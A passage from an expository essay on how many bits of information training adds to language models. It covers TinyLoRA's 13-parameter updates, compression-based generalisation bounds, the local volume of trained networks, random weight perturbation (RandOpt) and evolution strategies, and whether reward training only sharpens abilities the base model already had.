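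In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the update far smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the two strongest directions in which each weight matrix acts. Fixed random matrices define a few ways of recombining these directions, and training adjusts only how much of each recombination to add. Many layers can share these amounts, so the update can be as small as a single number.

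The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems with 7,500 for training and others for testing. An answer earned a reward only if its result matched the stored one exactly. Training just 13 parameters with this reward raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Each trained parameter takes 16 bits, so the 13-parameter update occupies 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

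The model answered each of the 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes through the data, for a total of 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 rewards. These can supply at most 90,000 bits, or about 72,000 if the pass rate in training was at least 76% throughout. The finished update can store less than one bit per 400 rewards, so nearly all the information in the rewards was lost before reaching the parameters. This is not surprising if most rewards bear on the same few questions. For instance, it might take thousands of noisy rewards to learn whether longer answers do better, but only a few bits to store the result.

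A 208-bit update can change the model's behaviour by more than 208 bits, because the same small change affects the answer to every problem. If accuracy on the 7,500 training problems also went from 76% to 91%, the KL divergence between the old and new answers, counting one answer per problem, is at least 818 bits. Similarly, the fixation of Kimura's allele could count as 10 bits although it settled only one yes-or-no question about the environment.

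Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of reward training over supervised training much as the blog post does. With k answers to a problem, the rewards supply at most k × H(p) bits, and features of an answer that don't affect success average out over repeated sampling. In supervised training, the written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the reasoning.

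But the experiment changed the source of the answers as well as the training method. Reward training used answers the model wrote itself, while supervised training used solutions from another source, whose style the model also had to learn. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the difference between 91% and 83% is due to the reward.

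### What did the 15-point gain measure?

The same paper reports a higher starting score for the same model in a set-up taken from an earlier project. There, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K without any training, 91.8% with 13 trained parameters, and 91.7% with all its parameters trained. The gain from 13 parameters is therefore 3.6 points in this set-up and 15 in the other, although the final scores are almost the same.

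The untrained model could evidently solve most of these problems already. Something about the first set-up, such as the wording of the prompt or the way the scoring program found the final answer, lowered its score by 12 points compared with the second. Reward training could recover those points by teaching the model to present its answers in the expected way, which should take very few bits. The baseline may instead be an error, since 76.0% is also the score that the second set-up gives for a smaller, three-billion-parameter version of the untrained model. Either way, most of the 15 points cannot count as new mathematical ability. The supervised score of 83% is also lower than the 88.2% that the model gets with no training in the second set-up.

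Harder tests give better evidence that a tiny update can matter. In the second set-up, which used about 8,500 difficult problems for training, training just 13 parameters raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 parameters, which hold 208 bits, achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. Presentation may account for part of this gain too, but the two averages come from the same set-up.

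Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Their comparison of model families fits this explanation. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The 208 bits are thus the size of an update to one particular model, and a different base model might need a much larger update for the same result.

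### From description length to a guarantee

The description length of an update also limits how much of a model's success can come from memorising its training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this idea into a guarantee about new problems of the same kind. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C × ln 2 + 2 × ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

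C is the update's description length in bits, m is the number of training problems, and n is the number of answers sampled per problem to measure accuracy. The result is a PAC-Bayes bound, where "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".

For a model fixed in advance, the chance that its accuracy on m random problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). But training uses the problems to choose the model, and might choose one that was merely lucky on them. To cover every possible choice, the proof gives each update with a C-bit description a share of about 2^−C of the permitted chance of error, δ. As in the proof about algorithmic specified complexity, these shares add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to δ × 2^−C and solving for t gives the formula's main term, the square root of (C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m). The other terms account for marking where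 a description ends and for the randomness of sampled answers.

For a 208-bit update trained on 7,500 problems, the formula would subtract about 10 points from the measured accuracy to give a 95% guarantee, provided that accuracy was measured from many answers per problem. For an update of 3 million 16-bit numbers, it would subtract thousands of points and guarantee nothing.

Zhu and colleagues compress the update in stages. They first train a "teacher" from Qwen3.5-4B with rewards, using an ordinary LoRA. A "student" then starts from the same base model, writes its own answers, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student uses TinyLoRA with 16 trainable numbers in each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in all. They then round each number to one of five values and encode the result. The encoded updates take between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte,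 and the students keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

The last column of the table applies the formula to these figures with δ = 5% and n = 64. It includes another 2.2 points because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 problems.

| Task | Problems | Description length (bits) | Deduction from measured accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
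| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The calculated deductions match the 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. The guaranteed accuracies are still 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The mathematics student's update has only 0.017 bits per problem, far too few to store the answers, so its improvement must come from something that applies to many problems. That could again include how answers are presented. In the database task, for example, an answer counts only if it appears between the required markers.

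The formula covers all possible updates at once, so it applies to whichever one the search returns, regardless of how the search found it. Zhu and colleagues could therefore train a teacher with far more parameters than the student and count only the student's bits. A student found by drawing random weights would get the same guarantee if it had the same description length and measured accuracy.

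For the same reason, the description length does not measure how many bits the reward supplied. The teacher's training used about 100,000 graded answers, and the student then learned from the teacher's probabilities, not directly from the grades. When Zhu and colleagues trained TinyLoRA on rewards without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. Short, effective updates existed, but training on the grades alone did not find them as reliably.

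The guarantee also requires the parts left out of the description (the base model, the random matrices and the decoding rule) to be independent of which problems were drawn. Algorithmic specified complexity places the same condition on its context. The random matrices meet this condition, but the base model may not, because several of the datasets draw on public sources that may have been in its pretraining data. If they were, the base model could already contain some of the answers, and the formula would not count them.

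A fresh test works better for someone who only wants to know how accurate a model is. If no one has used the test problems to choose the model, the terms containing C disappear. With 4,096 new problems and 64 answers to each, Zhu and colleagues' formula for that case deducts only about 2.4 points, however long the update's description is. But unlike the compression bound, such a test doesn't explain why the model's accuracy carries over to new problems.

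## How improbable is a trained model among random ones?

The description lengths in the previous section all start from a base model, so they leave out the bits added by pretraining. To count those bits, we need to start from the network before pretraining. At that point, developers set its weights, the parameters that multiply the signals passing through it, to small random numbers, usually drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. We can ask how likely such a draw is to produce a network that behaves like the trained one.

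In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated this probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They found it to be about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a number with 360 million zeros. The surprisal is 3.6 × 10^8 × log2 10 ≈ 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight.

### Measuring a neighbourhood of networks

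A random draw doesn't need to reproduce every weight exactly, so the target is a region of networks that behave like the trained one. Scherlis and Belrose compare two networks by the KL divergence between their next-token predictions, averaged over 20 pieces of text with 10,926 tokens in total. A network is in the region if its average divergence from the trained network is below 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) per token, and the same is true of every network on the straight line between them. The *local volume* is the probability that a network drawn from the initial distribution falls in this region.

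To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the divergence reaches the threshold. The distance travelled is the region's radius in that direction. In two dimensions, the region's area is π times the average squared radius. In n dimensions, its volume is proportional to the average nth power of the radius. Some weights, such as those attached to pixels that are always blank, have no effect on the model's output on the test data, so the region extends forever in those directions. They therefore weight each point along the line by its probability under the initial distribution, which keeps the total finite.

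The power n makes the average hard to estimate. With 31 million weights and every point weighted equally, a direction whose radius is 1% longer than another's contributes 1.01^31,000,000 ≈ 10^134,000 times as much. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the longest radii, which a sample of a thousand directions will almost certainly miss.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem with a *preconditioner*, which stretches the random directions towards those where the region is likely to be long. For Pythia, they base the preconditioner on data from Adam, a common training method that keeps a running average of the squared slope of the loss for each weight. A small average suggests that changing the weight makes little difference. A correction factor compensates for sampling these directions more often, so the average over all possible samples stays the same.

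Even with this help, the estimated volume is much more likely to be too small than too large. Its average before taking logarithms is the true volume, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude has a probability of at most 10^−100, and would barely affect a number with 360 million zeros. Because a smaller volume means more bits, the 1.2 billion bits are best read as an upper limit. Since large overestimates are so unlikely, the preconditioner that yields the largest volume is almost certainly the most accurate.

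### Why the estimate exceeds the size of the file

Storing 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes 992 million bits, about 200 million fewer than the surprisal. If the estimate were exact, 992 million fair coin tosses would be more likely to reproduce the trained weights perfectly than the real initialisation would be to land anywhere in the neighbourhood.

One possible reason is that the estimate misses most of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose analyse an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in many dimensions. If half of its axes have radius 1 and the other half have radius 100, its volume equals that of a sphere whose radius is the geometric mean, 10. But nearly all radii measured in random directions are about 1.4, because every random direction has a component along the short axes, which limits how far it extends inside the ellipsoid. The typical volume estimate is then too low by log2(10/1.4)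 ≈ 2.8 bits per dimension. In a network the size of Pythia 31M, that would add 88 million spurious bits to the surprisal. The preconditioner recovers part of the shortfall, but nobody knows how much remains.

The other possible reason is that the initial distribution is a poor code for trained weights. It is designed to get training started, and training may move some weights far from zero. Under a normal distribution, a weight five standard deviations out takes about 18 more bits to encode than one at the centre, not counting the bits needed for precision. The 32-bit format covers a huge range of sizes, so a large weight takes the same space in the file as a small one.

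The scale of the initial distribution therefore affects the answer even for the same trained network. Doubling the standard deviation adds one bit for each weight near zero, because it halves the probability density there. It subtracts about 12.5 bits for a weight that was originally five standard deviations from zero.

A uniform measure of volume avoids this problem, but it can give different results for two sets of weights that compute the same thing. In some networks, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves every output unchanged. If the unit has 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, the neighbourhood becomes twice as wide in 100 dimensions and half as wide in one. Its volume grows by a factor of 2^99, so the surprisal falls by 99 bits.

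Even a large change in the threshold has a fairly small effect on the total number of bits. Close to the trained weights, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the radius grows with the square root of the threshold and the volume with the threshold to the power n/2. The estimates for Pythia roughly follow this rule. Raising the threshold a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1 nat, would lower the total by about 103 million bits, or 3.3 per weight, leaving about 1.1 billion.

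The figure also depends on the choice of target. Scherlis and Belrose measure the probability of getting a network that behaves like this particular one. To measure bits of optimisation, one would instead count every network that predicts text at least as well, however differently it behaves. If a layer has 1,000 interchangeable units, rearranging them gives about 2^8,529 networks with identical behaviour, but including them all would lower the surprisal by only 8,529 bits. Nobody knows how much further the unrelated networks that predict equally well would lower it. The 1.2 billion bits are therefore roughly an upper limit on the optimisation that training achieved, since the networks in the neighbourhood all predict text about as well as Pythia does.

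### Training, overfitting and the volume hypothesis

The estimates are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute numbers, provided the errors are similar for each network. As Pythia 31M trained, its local volume fell quickly at first and then smoothly, so its surprisal rose. One would expect this if the network were taking in information from text.

Scherlis and Belrose also tested whether overfitted networks have smaller volumes. They trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and "poisoned" one by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both learned the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one did worse on new ones. As they had predicted, it also had the smaller volume. A network that has to give right answers on some images and wrong ones on others is more complicated, and fewer settings of the weights produce it.

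For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. This lasted until about step 30,000, when its errors on the poisoned images and on new ordinary images began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning slowed the network's learning at first. A network can therefore have a large volume because it has learned a simple rule or because it has not learned much yet, and one needs its training loss to tell which.

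These experiments bear on the *volume hypothesis*, a proposed explanation of why trained networks do well on data they have not seen. According to the hypothesis, simple functions take up far more of weight space than complicated ones, and among the functions that fit the data, training finds each with a probability roughly proportional to its volume. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, training is equivalent to drawing random networks until one fits, which is pure selection over random variation. Scherlis and Belrose cite an earlier study by Chiang and colleagues in which this method generalised about as well as gradient descent, but only on very simple tasks.

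They think the strongest form is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent favours some directions over others within a region. The odds that training ends in region A rather than region B are the ratio of the regions' volumes multiplied by the ratio of how strongly training concentrates networks inside each. They defend a weaker hypothesis, that the ratio of volumes matters more. The poisoning result is consistent with this hypothesis but compares only the volumes. Testing it would also require measuring how often training ends in each region, and for a language model nobody can do that by guessing and checking, because the odds are 2^1,200,000,000 to one against.

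### Moving the baseline to the pretrained weights

The odds are very different when the random draws are centred on a pretrained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to all the weights of pretrained models and tested the resulting models. They define *solution density* as the probability that such a change improves a model's score on a task by at least a given margin.

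They made 500 such changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. On the maths problems of GSM8K, the share of changed models that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% (a surprisal of 3.6 bits) to 60% (0.7 bits). If none of the 500 changed versions of the smallest model matched its GSM8K score, the true share is probably below 0.6%, a surprisal of at least 7.4 bits.

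Scoring at least as well as the original is an easy target, but the density of solutions also rose with model size when Gan and Isola required a definite improvement. The improvements were mostly specialised, so a change that helped with one task tended to hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola describe a large pretrained model as surrounded by a "thicket" of experts in different tasks, whereas good solutions near a small one are very rare.

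They reproduced the effect in a tiny network that predicts the next value of a curve. Random changes helped only when the network had been pretrained on varied curves. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 random changes gave a good continuation of a straight line. After pretraining on straight lines, waves and several other shapes, the changes produced many different continuations, and the best fitted the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and random changes could not improve it.

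### Guessing, checking and voting

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each on 200 training examples, and keeps the best 50. To answer a new question, it runs all 50 copies and returns the most common answer. The method uses no gradients and only one round of selection.

They compared RandOpt with GRPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older form of reward training that uses a second network to predict rewards. Each method used the same amount of training computation. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

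| Task | Base model | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 89.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| ROCStories (putting sentences in order) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |

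The comparison favours RandOpt because its 50 models vote, while PPO and GRPO each give a single answer. When Gan and Isola also let the other methods vote over 50 answers, their accuracy on Countdown rose to about 79%. Gan and Isola conclude that once a model is well pretrained, it doesn't matter much how one searches near it, and they do not present RandOpt as a better method.

RandOpt scored close to zero on Countdown when it started from untrained networks, whatever their size. It also failed to improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters. We would expect the failure with untrained networks from the local volume, since 5,000 tries can make up for only log2 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits of improbability.

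Some of the improvement was only in formatting. Gan and Isola sorted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers to 1,319 GSM8K test problems. RandOpt reached 86.7%. On 19.0% of the problems, the base model had already found the right number but presented it in a form that the checker rejected. RandOpt corrected wrong answers on another 12.3%, and got 0.7% wrong that the base model had got right.

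These shares imply that the base model started at about 56%. But Gan and Isola's comparison with PPO and GRPO lists the same model at 79.8% on the same test, and RandOpt at 87.1%. The two sets of scores must come from different checking rules or prompts, as with the two starting scores for the 13-parameter update. On the higher set of scores, RandOpt gained only about 7 points. Also, 50 models solved the 12.3% of problems by voting, so this share does not show that any single changed model had learned to solve them.

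### How much did the random weights contribute?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, separated the effect of changing the weights from that of selection and voting. They first ran Gan and Isola's code and obtained similar gains. Then they left the weights unchanged, had the model answer each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling, and took the most common answer.

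For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, this voting reached 92.1%, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt and 66.6% for a single answer. On MATH-500 it reached 77.7%, compared with 80.7% for RandOpt and 63.3% for a single answer. Such voting needs no reward or selection, because it relies on right answers being more common than any particular wrong one. Gan and Isola also tried voting, but in their tests it raised the model's Countdown score by only 2 points, to 66.8%. Much of RandOpt's apparent advantage over voting on Countdown therefore depended on a weak control.

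Selection still helped some weaker models. With a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, voting alone reached at most 34.3% on Countdown, while random changes to the weights with selection and voting reached 37.4%. But Dufour and colleagues found that selection can also work without changing the weights. They made each variant of the model by drawing a random number for each token in the vocabulary and adding it to that token's score whenever the model chose its next token, so the variant consistently favoured some tokens over others. The best 50 of 1,000 such variants, voting together, scored 90.7% on Countdown and 81.3% on MATH-500, about as well as RandOpt.

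They also prove that selection doesn't help if the random numbers are drawn afresh for each question. A variant's score on the 200 examples would then be no guide to its answers to new questions, so the 50 winners would do no better than 50 variants picked at random. Okasha noted that selection among organisms similarly requires heredity.

Dufour and colleagues show that RandOpt's gains are not in themselves evidence that the space around pretrained weights has useful structure. They do not deny that it may have such structure, and they did not test models with more than 7 billion parameters.

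### What the selection costs

A model in the best 50 of 5,000 is in the top 1%, so its surprisal under random changes is log2 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, which adds up to 332 bits for all 50. Identifying which 50 were chosen takes log2 of the number of ways to choose 50 models from 5,000, or about 400 bits. The extra 68 bits record that the other 4,950 were not chosen. A computer can regenerate each random change from a short number called a seed, so someone with the base model and the list of 5,000 seeds could rebuild all 50 models from those 400 bits.

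Scoring 5,000 models on 200 examples takes a million graded answers. If each grade is a pass or a fail, the grades can supply up to a million bits, so the selection keeps at most one bit in 2,500. The 13-parameter update, at 208 bits, was similarly small compared with the rewards used to train it.

The 400 bits also include selection for luck. Suppose 5,000 models all had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors. The best would score about 63% on 200 examples by chance. Naming the top 50 would still take 400 bits, even though they were no better than the rest.

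Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, checked for such luck in 18 models from seven families. They made 300 random changes to each model, kept the 20 that scored best on a selection set, and tested those 20 on separate examples. Specifying which 20 of the 300 were kept takes about 103 bits. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had selected changes that still improved them in the second test. On average, only a fifth of the selected changes passed this test, so most of the 103 bits went into choosing changes whose advantage did not carry over to the separate examples.

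The replication confirms that useful random changes exist in most of the models, but it gives less reason to call them dense. Model size may explain part of this. In six of the seven families, the largest instruction-tuned model that Gröger and colleagues tested had at most 8 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola report their highest density for a model with 32 billion.

Gröger and colleagues also tested why random search sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For each of nine simple behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input, they trained a fixed vector for every layer that produced the behaviour when added to the layer's output. They then measured the region around these vectors by stretching and rotating them until they lost half their effect. Random changes to the weights never produced a lasting improvement for behaviours in the narrowest quarter of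 these regions, and even in the widest quarter they did so in only 17% of cases. The success of random search thus depends on the size of the target region, as with local volume.

The number of candidates needed also depends on how they are drawn. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) adjusts the size of the random changes for different parts of the network. On GSM8K, 25 candidates drawn this way did better than the best 25 of 300 ordinary ones. Choosing 25 out of 300 takes about 121 bits. Keeping all 25 adjusted candidates takes none, and they still did better because the adjusted distribution already favoured useful changes.

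### Random changes in many rounds

RandOpt selects once. *Evolution strategies* repeat the process and combine the random changes, as recombination does in a sexual population. In the version that *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes, each round makes N random changes ε1 to εN, scores the changed models, and updates the weights θ by

θ(new) = θ + α × (Z1 × ε1 + … + ZN × εN) / N

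Here α is a step size, and Z is the number of standard deviations by which a changed model's reward exceeds the round's average. The update moves the model towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

Researchers had long assumed that such methods could not handle billions of weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports that 30 random changes per round are enough, and that the resulting models did much better on Countdown than models trained on reward with gradients. This is surprising because two random directions among 3 billion weights are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/55,000. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this is equally true of directions that earned high rewards, so any signal they share shows up only when many of them are averaged. Gan and Isola cite evidence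 that a small number of directions account for most of the improvement in reward. If so, errors in the billions of other directions do little harm.

Evolution strategies also give better evidence than RandOpt that random changes to weights can teach a model something, since they produce a single model that works without a vote. In Gan and Isola's tests, evolution strategies raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 10.0% to 55.6% on Countdown with one answer per question. GRPO reached 32.6%, and RandOpt reached 58.4% with 50 votes. The comparison with GRPO may partly reflect the settings. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO did not improve the Countdown score, while evolution strategies raised it from 10.8% to 60.3%.

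These runs tried 30 changes in each of 167 rounds, or about 5,000 changes, the same number as RandOpt. Ranking 30 models takes log2(30!) ≈ 108 bits, so the rankings alone could supply up to about 18,000 bits. Choosing 50 of 5,000 models once takes about 400 bits. As with the sealed key, repeated selection can supply far more information than a single selection from the same number of tries.

### Where the other billion bits come from

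Both baselines sample random points in weight space, centred on zero for random initialisation and on the pretrained weights for RandOpt.

| Baseline | Outcome | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation of 31 million weights | A network that behaves like Pythia 31M | At most about 1.2 billion |
| Random changes to a pretrained model with 0.5 billion parameters | At least the original score on Countdown | 3.6 |
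| Random changes to a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters | At least the original score on Countdown | 0.7 |
| 5,000 random changes to one pretrained model | The set of the best 50 | About 400 |

The rows concern different models and targets, so the ratio between two figures is not meaningful. But they show how much a trained model's improbability depends on the choice of baseline. A slightly changed copy of a pretrained model is still extraordinarily unlikely to arise from random initialisation. RandOpt does not have to supply the bits for that improbability, because it samples around weights that pretraining has already found.

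## Does reward training create abilities that the base model lacked?

Random changes to a pretrained model's weights sometimes improve it, although Gan and Isola found that part of the improvement is only better formatting. Many machine-learning researchers suspect that reward training also brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining and adds no new ones. On this view, called the *sharpening hypothesis*, reward training makes the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already give.

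Dembski's claim is broader. In a 2025 conversation summarised in Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI*, he describes an Easter egg hunt in which a guide calls "warmer" or "colder", and he asks where the guide got the information. He doesn't discuss reward training, but its scoring rule guides the search in the same way. He also calls artificial general intelligence a myth, partly because machines need far more data than people do. Tesla's driving system, for example, learns from billions of video frames. But that comparison is about efficiency, and a system that needs more data can still learn something new.

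Under the sharpening hypothesis, the information comes from the base model, while Dembski's principle allows it to come from any source the system has access to, including the grader. If a model learned something from its rewards that the base model lacked, that would refute the sharpening hypothesis but not Dembski's principle.

### Possible, reachable and reliable answers

An answer can be "already present" in a base model in at least three senses. The weakest is that the answer is *possible*, meaning that the model gives it a probability above zero. This is true of almost any text, because a language model normally gives every token some probability at every step. In the same sense, it is possible for a monkey typing at random to produce *Hamlet*. Reward training cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, but this limit rules out very few answers.

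An answer is *reachable* if it turns up within a practical number of samples. With 1,000 samples, an answer with a surprisal of 10 bits has a 62% chance of appearing at least once, and one with a surprisal of 20 bits has about a 0.1% chance. An answer is *reliable* if the model gives it on most single attempts, which is what matters to someone who asks only once.

Suppose training raises the probability of a correct proof from one in a million to one in two. The proof was already possible, so in that sense training created nothing. But before training it was very unlikely to appear in 1,000 samples, and its surprisal has since fallen by about 19 bits. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether an ability is "present" when the model could possibly produce the answer, or only when it is likely to do so within a given number of samples. Most of the research concerns the second sense,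 reachability.

### How pass@k can fall while accuracy rises

Researchers measure reachability with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem with pass rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model's pass@k on a test is the average over the problems, so pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy.

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The base model solves each easy problem in 40% of attempts and each hard one in 0.5%. Training raises the pass rate on the easy problems to 90% but lowers it on the hard ones to 0.01%, perhaps because the hard problems need an unusual approach that rarely works on the easy ones.

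| Samples per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k (%) | Trained model's pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 69.7 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 54.8 |

The trained model is more than twice as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model does better when each gets seven or more attempts. On the hard problems, training has raised the surprisal of a correct answer from 7.6 to 13.3 bits. The base model is the better choice for someone who can draw 1,000 samples and check them automatically.

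### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to reward-trained versions of the same models. They drew 128 answers per problem on tests such as GSM8K and 1,024 on two school competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k increased. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and visual reasoning.

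They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through one training run on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the collection.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems (%) | pass@256, training problems (%) | pass@1, new problems (%) | pass@256, new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
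| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By step 150, accuracy on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, or about seven problems. Most of the fall came later, when the model was overfitting and its accuracy was still rising quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on new ones. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and three of them left pass@256 on the new problems slightly above the base model's. These results are better evidence that ordinary reward training adds few reachable solutions than that it necessarily removes them.

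Models also solved mostly the same problems before and after reward training. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a group of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not solved.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model occasionally got right when it answered without any reasoning. This left 18 of the 30, and the pattern persisted. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of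 25 for the trained model. On AIME the check covered only about half a dozen problems per model, so it is weaker evidence about the hardest mathematics. The programming results are better evidence, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

Contamination is harder to rule out. If a base model saw a problem and its solution in pretraining, pass@k will count memory as ability, which favours the sharpening hypothesis. AIME 2024 took place before the release of Qwen2.5, so its problems could have been in the pretraining data. The main programming test, LiveCodeBench, used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

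Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning paths. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's *perplexity* on the trained model's answers, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal per token. It was about as low as for the more predictable of the base model's own answers. But small differences per token add up over a long answer, so an extra 0.02 bits per token makes a 1,000-token answer about a million times less probable. Similar perplexity therefore doesn't show that the base model would produce such answers within a feasible number of samples.

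By contrast, a model trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its own base model by a wide margin along the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can add reasoning patterns that rewards alone do not. The comparison doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1 got those patterns, which may have come from its own extensive reward training.

Two later studies agree with the main finding, though neither is a demanding test. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 samples. The trained model solved 19, none of them among the ten the base model had missed. The developer cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but 30 problems are too few to detect a small gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before training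 and correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but its single samples were already correct 23.5% of the time, so these problems were not far beyond its ability. The same study found that longer training improved reasoning modestly and formatting much more.

Gröger and colleagues also tested for latent ability with their trained vectors, which they add to each layer's output and keep the same for every question. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, these vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, within 0.1 points of an ordinary LoRA. Because the vectors don't vary between questions, whatever distinguishes one question's answer from another's must come from the base model. The exception was tasks with arbitrary rules, such as a made-up cipher. A base model can't know such a rule in advance, so training has to add it. These experiments used tasks with known answers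 and did not test reward training specifically.

### Does the base model set a ceiling?

The coin example and Avida showed that an ability far out of reach at the start can still evolve in steps if those steps bring rewards. Selection in general is therefore not limited to what is within reach at the start, although Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound on what reward training can achieve.

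A pass-or-fail grade on one very hard problem gives no partial credit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that under GRPO, if every answer in a group fails, the problem has no effect on the update because no answer differs from the group's average. With a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 and groups of eight answers, this happens 99.2% of the time.

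They worked around the difficulty with a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose about 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 samples, trained the model briefly on the teacher's structured solutions, and then applied GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The gain shows that a small amount of outside help can move the limit, but it doesn't show what rewards do alone, because the teacher's solutions supplied information that the grades did not.

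Rewards on other problems can also help, since the same parameters produce all of a model's answers. Training on easier problems may raise the pass rate on a hard one until the model solves it for the first time, and GRPO can then reinforce the solution. This would happen slowly, so a short training run could end before the first solution.

### Longer training and the newest studies

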